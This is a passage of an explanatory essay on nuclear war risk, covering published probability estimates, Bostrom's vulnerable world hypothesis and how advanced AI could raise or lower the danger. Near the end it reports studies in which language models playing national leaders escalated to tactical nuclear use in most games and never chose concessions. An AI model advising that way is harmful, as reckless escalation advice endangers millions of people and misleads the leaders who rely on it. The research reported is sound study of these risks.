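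Deterrence cannot eliminate the risk of nuclear war, because it cannot prevent a launch by mistake. Scouras adds that deterrence depends on the risk that any nuclear use might grow into a full-scale war, so governments that rely on it must accept some risk of the war they want to prevent. He also warns that cutting arsenals could make a nuclear war less destructive but more likely, and that nobody knows which effect would outweigh the other.

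### Building an estimate from steps

Some researchers break the path to war into steps and estimate the chance of each one, as engineers do for accidents at nuclear power plants. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, applied this method to a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis. In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), he counted three events in 50 years that could have started a crisis over Cuba, a rate of 6 per cent a year. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) lists the three events: the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. One of the three led to a major crisis, so Hellman put the chance of such an event doing so at a third. He put the chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear use at 10 to 50 per cent.

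Multiplying these figures gives a hazard of nuclear use of 0.2 to 1 per cent a year. With the same range of 10 to 50 per cent for the final step, from first use to full-scale war, the low and high results are

$$0.06 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 0.02\%$$

$$0.06 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5\%$$

That range, which Hellman published in 2008, covers only crises over Cuba, so the risk from all causes should be higher. But he chose Cuba because it had already produced the worst crisis on record, and the one-in-three figure depends on that single case. Ruhl reports that Hellman puts the risk of nuclear war from any cause at about 1 per cent a year and thinks the true figure could be ten times lower or higher.

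*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022), written after Russia invaded Ukraine, compared the risk of nuclear disaster to Russian roulette, with one pull of the trigger every fifteen years before the invasion and one every year during the war. With a six-chamber revolver, the risk is about 1.2 per cent a year before the invasion and 17 per cent a year during the war. At 17 per cent a year, the chance of disaster over four years would be 52 per cent. No nuclear weapon exploded in the first four years of the war, which is modest evidence that 17 per cent is too high.

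Hellman admits that the method suits nuclear war less well than a power plant, because crises vary in seriousness and depend on how people behave, whereas a cooling pump either works or fails. But he argues that an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred and still be useful, because relying on deterrence would be justified if the risk were 1 in 100 million a year but not if it were 1 in 100. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, his call for serious studies eventually led Congress to order one on methods for analysing nuclear risk.

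Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled a different route to nuclear war, in which Russia or the United States mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counter-attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

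In the American system, operators hold a conference to check a first alarm from satellites or radar. If a second type of sensor confirms the alarm, they call a higher-level conference, and if they then have high confidence in the warning, they brief the president. Missiles fired from a nearby submarine could leave almost no time to decide. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm periods both countries would wait until satellites and radar had both detected an attack, but that in a crisis one of them might be enough. In a crisis, weaker alarms could therefore reach a leader who is already expecting an attack.

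The model has a "Danger Calm" case, in which a leader might believe a false alarm at any time, and a "Safe Calm" case, in which a mistaken launch can happen only during a crisis. It also includes the possibility that either country might mistake a terrorist nuclear explosion for an attack by the other.

The last step, from false warning to launch, is the hardest to estimate. Figures on American false alarms from 1977 to 1983 are public, but there are no data on how often a leader who gets a convincing false warning would launch. Suppose a serious alarm occurs every two years, one in ten reaches the president, and one president in fifty launches. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 per cent a year. If one in five launches, it is 1 per cent, and no published record can show which is closer. Barrett noted in a 2016 paper for RAND that the United States did not appear to use any method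 consistently to assess this risk.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people for their judgement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts in various fields and 89 superforecasters, people who have done better than most experts and intelligence analysts in large prediction contests. Participants discussed each other's forecasts and then revised their own. They estimated the probability that, by 2100, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 per cent of the people alive within a five-year period. The median was 4 per cent among 88 superforecasters and 8 per cent among 13 nuclear experts.

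The institute's 2024 survey, by Williams and colleagues, used a lower death threshold and included more nuclear specialists. Respondents estimated the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5 per cent among 110 experts, 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters and 10 per cent among 401 members of the American public. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

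The median expert put the chance of China invading Taiwan before 2030 at 25 per cent and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert also thought that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed at least 500 people would triple the risk, but put the chance of such fighting by 2030 at only 5 per cent.

The table converts several estimates into annual hazards, assuming that the hazard stays constant over the period in each question.

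| Event | Basis of the estimate | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear use in war | Laplace's rule, 81 years without one | 1.2% |
| Any nuclear war | Average of published estimates, 2023 | about 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | Professional forecasters, 2022 | 0.35% |
| Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | Four-step chain, 2008 | 0.02–0.5% |
| More than 10 million deaths | Nuclear experts, 2024 | 0.24% |
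| More than 10 million deaths | Superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity | Nuclear experts, 2022 | 0.11% |
| Death of more than 10% of humanity | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% |

The average in the second row is Ruhl's. Luisa Rodriguez had earlier got 1.1 per cent by averaging many of the same estimates, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The forecast for 2022 comes from Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, whose forecasters thought the most likely route to nuclear escalation was an accident or a false alarm. In autumn that year, American intelligence reportedly saw a 50 per cent chance that President Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. This is compatible with the Metaculus forecast, which is for a full-scale war rather than limited use after an encirclement that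 didn't happen.

The estimates in the table differ partly because the questions cover different events. But the superforecasters gave about the same annual risk for 10 million deaths as for the death of a tenth of humanity, more than eighty times as many people. They made these forecasts in different years and for different periods, so the two are not strictly inconsistent, but they suggest that the estimates depend only loosely on the size of the war.

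There is also little evidence that anyone can forecast such events well. Superforecasters proved their skill mostly on questions that resolved within about six months. About a fifth of the experts emailed for the 2024 survey chose to complete it, and few of them came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East. Some earlier estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism look much too high in hindsight. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of terrorists exploding a nuclear bomb in an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of reaching late 2026 without such an attack would have been about 1 per cent.

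People still disagree widely when asked about a specific crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) asked 36 experts and skilled forecasters about hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of each step of escalation, from 100 more deaths, through a nuclear alert, a nuclear explosion in the region and American nuclear use, to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis involving China, their estimates for that last step differed by a factor of 10²⁰.

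Some of that disagreement comes from multiplying probabilities. Giving each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance produces an overall chance of 1 in 100,000, while giving each step 1 per cent produces 1 in 10 billion. The participants also disagreed about the route. For each crisis, they named between them five to eight different paths as the most likely way to reach the final outcome. They were more optimistic about limiting a war after it had started. In about two-thirds of cases, by their estimates, a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary used nuclear weapons in the region and least likely to end in an attack on an American state. If they are right, the chance of a full-scale war is well below the chance of any nuclear use.

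Most of these estimates of the annual probability of a very large nuclear war fall between about 0.05 and 0.5 per cent, which gives 5 to 39 per cent over a century. The tournament and survey medians are all in the lower half of that range. The true figure could lie outside it, but believing that the figure is much lower would require more confidence in deterrence than 81 years without such a war can justify.

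### Extinction by nuclear war

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000 by 2100. The median was 0.074 per cent among superforecasters and 0.55 per cent among nuclear experts. Earlier estimates for roughly the next century range from 0.005 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, though their definitions of the outcome differ. In 2020, Toby Ord put the probability of existential catastrophe through nuclear war by 2120 at 0.1 per cent. Scouras sees no credible nuclear war scenario in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the Earth.

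Dividing the tournament's median forecasts for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests that superforecasters expect roughly one catastrophe in 54 to end in extinction, and nuclear experts one in 15. Both figures are hard to reconcile with even the worst famine estimate, which would leave more than a billion people alive. The forecasters may have been allowing for much larger arsenals or worse weapons later in the century. The Forecasting Research Institute found that disagreement about nuclear winter also contributed to the differences between their estimates.

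## The argument that the world is already in a fragile technological state

Even if a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, a large one could devastate civilisation, and a small annual risk adds up over centuries. The world is in a fragile technological state if existing technology lets one failure or decision devastate civilisation and nothing reliably prevents it. A common argument goes further and predicts disaster:

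1. States own weapons whose use could devastate civilisation.
2. Every year there is some chance that they will use those weapons on a large scale.
3. Nothing in sight removes that chance.
4. Given enough time, devastation is therefore the default outcome.

### How well each step holds up

The claim that nuclear weapons could devastate civilisation is well supported for a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, but for smaller wars it depends on disputed soot estimates. A war that stopped after one or two explosions would not devastate civilisation, so the argument depends on the probability of a very large war, which is lower than the probability of any nuclear use.

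Hardly anyone denies that there is some chance of such a war each year, but the size of that chance determines how long "enough time" is. If the annual chance stayed at 0.5 per cent, near the top of most estimates for a very large war, the probability of at least one such war would reach 50 per cent after about 140 years. At 0.05 per cent, it would take about 1,400 years.

The conclusion also depends on what happens to the hazard over those centuries. If the hazard in year *t* is *pₜ*, the probability of never having a very large nuclear war is

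$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p_t)$$

This product shrinks to zero only if the sum of the annual hazards grows without limit, as it does when the hazard is constant. If the hazard instead starts at 0.2 per cent a year and halves every century, the annual hazards add up to 0.2 in the first century, 0.1 in the second and 0.05 in the third. The total over all centuries is 0.4, so the chance of ever having the war is about 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

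Devastation is therefore nearly certain only if nothing ever permanently lowers the hazard. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because it is a much stronger claim than that nothing now in sight will permanently lower the hazard. Nobody can say what governments or defences will exist in 2166, just as nobody in 1886 foresaw nuclear weapons.

Someone can believe that the world is already fragile without predicting that it is heading for devastation. The claim is only that some weapons could devastate civilisation and that nothing reliably prevents their use. Deterrence discourages deliberate attacks but cannot stop a mistaken launch, and in the United States the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval. Control of the weapons can also change hands suddenly. Bostrom notes that during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters at one point held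 all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom asks more generally whether some technology could make devastation the default. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he credits luck rather than careful policy.

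Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make civilisational devastation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people and governments have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

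He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause it | "Safe first strike" |
| 2b | Very many people each have a reason to do a little damage, and the total is devastating | A much worse form of global warming |
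| 0 | A hidden risk causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. But in 1954 the American hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists were wrong about the yield and not about whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

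An online essay, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, objects that if draws from the urn are independent, earlier inventions cannot reduce the risk from later ones. This is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but it weakens the hypothesis less, because Bostrom says vulnerabilities can close as well as open and recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

### A bomb that anyone could make

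Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that Szilard instead found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some glass and a piece of metal.

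Szilard would have to tell other physicists why they should keep quiet, which would spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would make people wonder why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery anyway. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and scraps would remain everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors give up electricity and glass, and the authorities execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can still build a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as their descendants relearn how to make glass and generators.

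A large population is enough to produce this outcome without a conspiracy. Bostrom finds it plausible that, if mass destruction were this easy, more than one person in a million would commit it and no threat of punishment would stop them. Among 8.3 billion people, that is more than 8,300, about twice the number of nuclear warheads now deployed. He thinks the great majority of cities might survive if a bomb of a few kilotons took five fairly skilled people a year to build.

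Real history did not come close to this case, because the material for a bomb is hard to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that the energy itself is cheap. At wholesale prices, about $50,000 would buy as much electrical energy as a one-kiloton explosion releases. The United States' B83 bomb cost even less for its yield, about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including research and testing. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, because the United States had to build a new industry before making its first bomb.

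Better ways of producing plutonium or enriched uranium could make a home-made bomb easier to build. Bostrom would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, since it might allow enrichment with less energy and in smaller plants. Some people would be willing to build a bomb this way. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear weapons, though as far as anyone knows no such group has ever had one.

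### A world without secure retaliation

In the "safe first strike" scenario, only advanced states can build nuclear weapons, as in reality, but none can protect its arsenal. Submarines are easy to track, launches are hard to detect, and each explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a wider area than it really would. Whoever strikes first destroys the other side and survives almost unharmed.

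A simple calculation shows why this would be so dangerous. Let *a* be the loss a state expects from retaliation if it strikes first, *b* the loss if its enemy strikes first, and *q* the chance that the enemy is about to strike. Considering only these losses, striking first looks better when

$$q > \frac{a}{b}$$

If the enemy has a secure second-strike capability, its retaliation would do nearly as much damage as an enemy first strike, so a state would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking first made sense. If striking first would reduce that damage to a twentieth, believing that an attack was 5 per cent likely would be enough to justify it. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. The risk of nuclear winter would make striking first less attractive, but only if leaders believed in it, and Bostrom notes that Cold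 War planners largely ignored the possibility.

The Cold War came much closer to this case than to easy nukes. Until both superpowers had fairly secure second-strike forces in the mid-1960s, American war plans put much more emphasis on destroying the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis. Even later, Soviet submarines may have been less safe than people thought. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that at one time the navy knew exactly where they all were. But the Soviet Union also had many land-based missiles, so losing its submarines would not have disarmed it. The United States also did not attack from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, or in the 1950s, when it was far ahead. This suggests that a government with a favourable chance to strike first will not always take it.

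### How Bostrom classifies the real arsenals

Bostrom calls the real atomic bomb a grey ball. Governments can cause devastation with it, but the threat of retaliation from forces that would survive a first strike gives them a strong reason not to use it, so today's arsenals don't clearly meet his definition of a type 2a vulnerability.

That classification depends partly on the period, because the hypothesis sets no time limit on "extremely likely". If the risk of a very large nuclear war were a constant 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one would be 18 per cent over a century and 86 per cent over a thousand years. The same weapons could therefore be classed as a grey ball over the shorter period and a black ball over the longer one.

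Bostrom treats the Cold War mainly as evidence about politics. Both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and both could have reduced the risk by getting rid of most of their weapons. Instead, he estimates, the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. He concludes that it would be unwise to rely on governments to cooperate in time to deal with a more dangerous technology. That is a reasonable lesson, but the Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so it doesn't show that failure to cooperate makes devastation extremely likely.

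The remedies Bostrom discusses differ with the type of danger. For easy nukes, states would need to watch everyone all the time. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck, at a cost of about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Surveillance of citizens would do little about today's arsenals, because states own them. Dealing with those arsenals would take a global authority strong enough to dismantle every state's weapons and inspect for new ones, perhaps while keeping some weapons itself. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a bad ideology could capture a world government permanently, and he does not judge whether the protection is worth those risks.

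### Destructive tools and fragile systems

Civilisation might also collapse without anyone using a weapon. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that useful inventions accumulate and come to depend on each other, until a failure in one place can bring down the rest. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

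He begins with a basic model. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and part *i* independently has a probability *Fᵢ* of failing in a given period, the probability that the system fails is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-F_i)$$

If a system needs every part to work, and each part has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing, the system has about a 10 per cent chance of failing with 100 parts and about a 63 per cent chance with 1,000. Backups reduce the danger, but they cost money and can share a weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

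Manheim expects firms to spend too little on reliability because a firm that fails loses its own business but doesn't bear the harm to everyone else. Moderate spending could even make a collapse worse. If it makes failures rare but doesn't eliminate them, people build larger and more tightly connected systems between failures and lose the equipment and skills to go back to simpler ones.

A global collapse would also require failures to spread between systems or have a common cause. Manheim gives examples of each condition but doesn't measure whether civilisation as a whole is becoming more fragile. He accepts that cheap ways of making systems robust, or better ways of finding faults in advance, could reverse the trend towards fragility.

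Nuclear weapons support Bostrom's view more than Manheim's. They are a destructive tool, and today's arsenals could have killed hundreds of millions of people even in the simpler economies of 1950. The closest nuclear equivalent to the failures Manheim describes is a false alarm that a warning system passes to a leader with only minutes to decide, but even that alarm is dangerous because of the weapons.

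Interdependence matters more for what happens after the explosions. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) criticises early research for treating the hazard, such as an asteroid impact, as the whole risk, when the harm also depends on how the global system responds. In a nuclear war, the blast and soot are the hazard, and Brazil's need for foreign fertiliser is one of the vulnerabilities. A more interdependent world could therefore suffer more from the same war, but that doesn't show that complexity alone would cause a collapse.

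The difference affects what governments should do. Manheim says policing would not reduce the danger he describes, but investing in resilient technology would. Spare transformers and stored food would also save lives after a nuclear war, but would do little to make the war less likely.

### Whether the danger is temporary

Some people who think the present danger is high expect it to fall later. Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and quickly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some limit the use of that power and survive what he called the "time of perils", while others perish. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called the present the hinge of history, and thought humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. Ord dates the dangerous period from the first nuclear test, in July 1945. He puts the risk of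 existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and attributes only a small part of that to nuclear war.

A risk that high cannot last long. At one in six per century, the chance of surviving twenty centuries is less than 3 per cent, so either the risk falls or a catastrophe happens. This calculation doesn't show which will come first. If the risk falls far enough, eventual devastation is no longer the default outcome.

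The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, thinks the hypothesis is probably false, and shows how much depends on it. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

$$\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, the future is worth four times as much as one century when that risk is 20 per cent, and nearly a thousand times as much when it is 0.1 per cent. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century, whatever the risk is. This is because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove but less future to save. People who think extinction is likely therefore can't assume that making one century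 safer is astronomically valuable, unless they also expect the risk to fall.

Suppose now that the danger lasts *N* centuries and the risk then drops to a lower level, *s* per century. Most of the value of reducing this century's risk comes from the improved chance of reaching safety:

$$f \times r(1-r)^{N-1} \times \frac{v(1-s)}{s}$$

Reducing risk this century has very high value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is close to zero. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century, and an action cuts it by a tenth for one century. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent per century, the action is worth about 160 times as much as the present century. If the danger lasts twenty centuries before the same fall, the action is worth only about three times as much as the present century. If the danger lasts two centuries but the later risk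 is 1 per cent, it is worth less than twice as much.

It is hard to say what would bring such safety, though some people hope that advanced AI would. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, societies get safer as they do more safety research. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* notes that the model relies on this research cutting risk exponentially and fast. Other writers look to settling space. A self-sufficient colony might survive a nuclear war on Earth, though it would not prevent one. Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's treatment of space settlement but agrees that dealing with risks one at a time would not solve the problem. In a later article, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls the time of perils a "questionable empirical assumption".

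Thorstad models every catastrophe as extinction, after which nothing of value happens, so his figures don't apply directly to a nuclear war that leaves a billion survivors, but his point about lasting safety does. If the hazard of a very large nuclear war is 0.2 per cent a year, a treaty that halves it for fifty years reduces the chance of such a war over a thousand years by less than one percentage point. The treaty still cuts the chance of war during those fifty years from about 9.5 per cent to 4.9 per cent, which matters to the people alive then and is a good reason to want it whatever happens later.

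### Doubts about the vulnerable world hypothesis

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is steadily making it easier for small groups to do great harm. He had never seen data showing such a trend, though many people claim there is one for guns, poisons, germs and hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and that heavier weapons need large support teams.

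Hanson's doubt is a good reason not to assume that the world is moving towards easy nukes. It is a weaker objection to the argument from existing arsenals, because states already have the money and the teams. Cost is also less of a barrier to theft, as a commenter on his post observed, because a thief doesn't pay to develop the weapon.

He also worries about basing policy on extreme cases. Bostrom looks for disasters that stronger government might prevent, but stronger government could also cause equally extreme disasters, and nobody knows how to weigh one kind against the other. This is a serious objection to building a world government or universal surveillance now, but not to narrower measures such as better warning systems.

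Nielsen describes a contrary view, the friendly world hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He calls it a very rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis and sees the two as ends of a continuum. He implicitly believed it for most of his life, but now thinks the past century of science gives reason to doubt it.

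Both hypotheses can be true, because Bostrom's is about the devastation of civilisation and Nielsen's is about its extinction. A world that suffered a devastating nuclear war every few centuries and recovered each time would fit both. Existing arsenals could produce such a world, so they are weak evidence against the friendly world hypothesis, even for someone who thinks a large nuclear war is likely.

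Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all future technologies. He also warns that a safe past doesn't guarantee a safe future. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never see a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, they might set the whole surface alight with a single spark and a little oxygen. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry.

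### Large cuts under ordinary politics

The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by 83 per cent since 1986, which is the best historical evidence against the claim that nothing will remove the danger. Governments achieved this without universal surveillance or a world government. South Africa dismantled its whole arsenal around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Bostrom describes nuclear disarmament so far as limited, but he acknowledges another success of ordinary diplomacy, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

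These cuts show that some nuclear dangers can be reduced even in the semi-anarchic default condition. But they don't show that the danger is going away, because most were made in the unusual period when the Cold War was ending, and the usable stockpile is growing again. A false alarm could start a war even between two countries with only a few hundred warheads each.

How much further arsenals would have to shrink depends on the soot estimates. According to the famine study by Xia's team, 250 explosions of 50 kilotons each would be enough to devastate civilisation. That is only about 2 per cent of the world's warheads, so arsenals would have to shrink by about another 98 per cent before such a war became impossible. If much less soot reached the stratosphere, far smaller cuts might be enough.

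Bostrom notes that even complete disarmament could be temporary, because states could rebuild their weapons. But rebuilding would take months or years, while missiles on high alert can be launched within minutes. A false alarm could not lead a government without assembled weapons to start a nuclear war.

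## How advanced AI could raise or lower the nuclear danger

If nuclear war and AI were unrelated dangers, combining them would be easy. With an annual probability *n* of a large nuclear war and *a* of some other catastrophe caused by AI, the chance of at least one of them in a year would be

$$1-(1-n)(1-a)$$

For small probabilities, this is almost the same as adding *n* and *a*. But AI may also change *n*, because armed forces are adopting it and governments fear falling behind in it. The calculation should therefore use *k* × *n* in place of *n*, where *k* is an unknown factor that could be above or below one.

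Uncertainty about whether AI will raise or lower the risk of nuclear war itself increases the expected risk. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests that, before looking at any details, one might think AI as likely to cut the risk tenfold as to raise it tenfold. If the hazard of a very large nuclear war is 0.2 per cent a year, the risk over twenty years is about 4 per cent. A tenfold cut in the annual hazard would lower that to 0.4 per cent, while a tenfold rise would raise it to 33 per cent. The average of the two is about 17 per cent, roughly four times the original risk. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but smaller factors also raise the average, because multiplying a low risk adds more than dividing it by the same factor removes.

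### Warning systems and advice to leaders

Leaders learn of an attack and order a response through a network of sensors, command posts and communication links. The American network has more than 250 systems, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would help speed up human decisions. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), think that nuclear uses of AI are for now a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

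An AI error could reach a president in a few steps. Software mistakes a flash of heat for a missile launch and gives it a high confidence score. Officers with only minutes to act tell the president that a system with an excellent record has rated an attack as almost certain. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so the developers must have trained and tested the system on simulated attacks, and its record would show only how well it recognises those. An officer used to trusting the software might not stop to ask, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, whether the reported attack made sense.

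Enemies could also cause such errors on purpose. The Modern War Institute essay describes attackers inserting fake images into a satellite feed, or imitating the voice and face of someone in the chain of command. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to and spread AI-generated images online.

The greater concern in the same commentary is time. It counts hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets, among the weapons that AI makes possible, and estimates that they could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This is probably too pessimistic about warning as a whole, because infrared satellites can still detect the rocket that launches a glider. But radar confirmation comes late because gliders fly low, and that confirmation is the main protection against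 a false alarm from the satellites.

People and older computers already make such mistakes, which casts doubt on this mechanism. AI would add a check if officers had to confirm its warnings independently, and it would raise the risk mainly if it replaced an existing one.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The best-known evidence on what AI might advise comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

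Every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and showed the change only to the side that had chosen it.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. When one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

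Deadlines made a large difference. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, mostly because it held back while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time.

AI Frontiers wrongly describes the headline result as models reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". The figure is the share of games, and an average game had about 31 choices of action. If two players each chose nuclear use on only 1.9 per cent of their turns, at least one would still use a nuclear weapon in about 45 per cent of games.

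That 1.9 per cent comes from a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. The model that chose nuclear use most often, a newer version of Gemini, did so in 1.9 per cent of answers. The two studies are hard to compare, because Jensen's team asked single questions and Payne's models played games lasting many turns. But they suggest that the long, competitive games account for much of the 95 per cent.

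Payne's study has other limits. It covered only 21 games, and no people played the same games for comparison. The instructions gave the leaders personalities, including a taste for risk, and told some of them that their opportunity might not come again. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Older models had already shown a tendency to escalate in simulations from 2024.

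The two studies are better evidence that a model's advice is unstable than of what a real government would do, which neither can predict. When Jensen's team put each escalation question to a model five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for just 43 per cent of the questions. A president who asked once would get a fluent recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

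### Whether governments would let a machine decide

AI Frontiers argues that governments will not hand the launch decision to AI. Opponents could manipulate the system's inputs, and there has been no nuclear war for it to learn from. Political leaders, especially autocrats, also don't give away the most important decision of their lives. In China, one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, holds authority over nuclear weapons. There is also little military demand, because AI helps most with finding and hitting thousands of moving targets, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

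This is convincing about the decision to start a war, but less so about retaliation, where a state may fear that its leaders will be killed before they can order it. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for that case. Russia reportedly still has it, and some American analysts want an AI version for the United States. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, though that could mean officers following standing orders. Such a system deters an attack on the leadership but could also turn a false report of one into a real war.

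The argument also does not apply to advice from AI. A leader who would never let software launch a missile might still believe its assessment that the enemy was about to launch one.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

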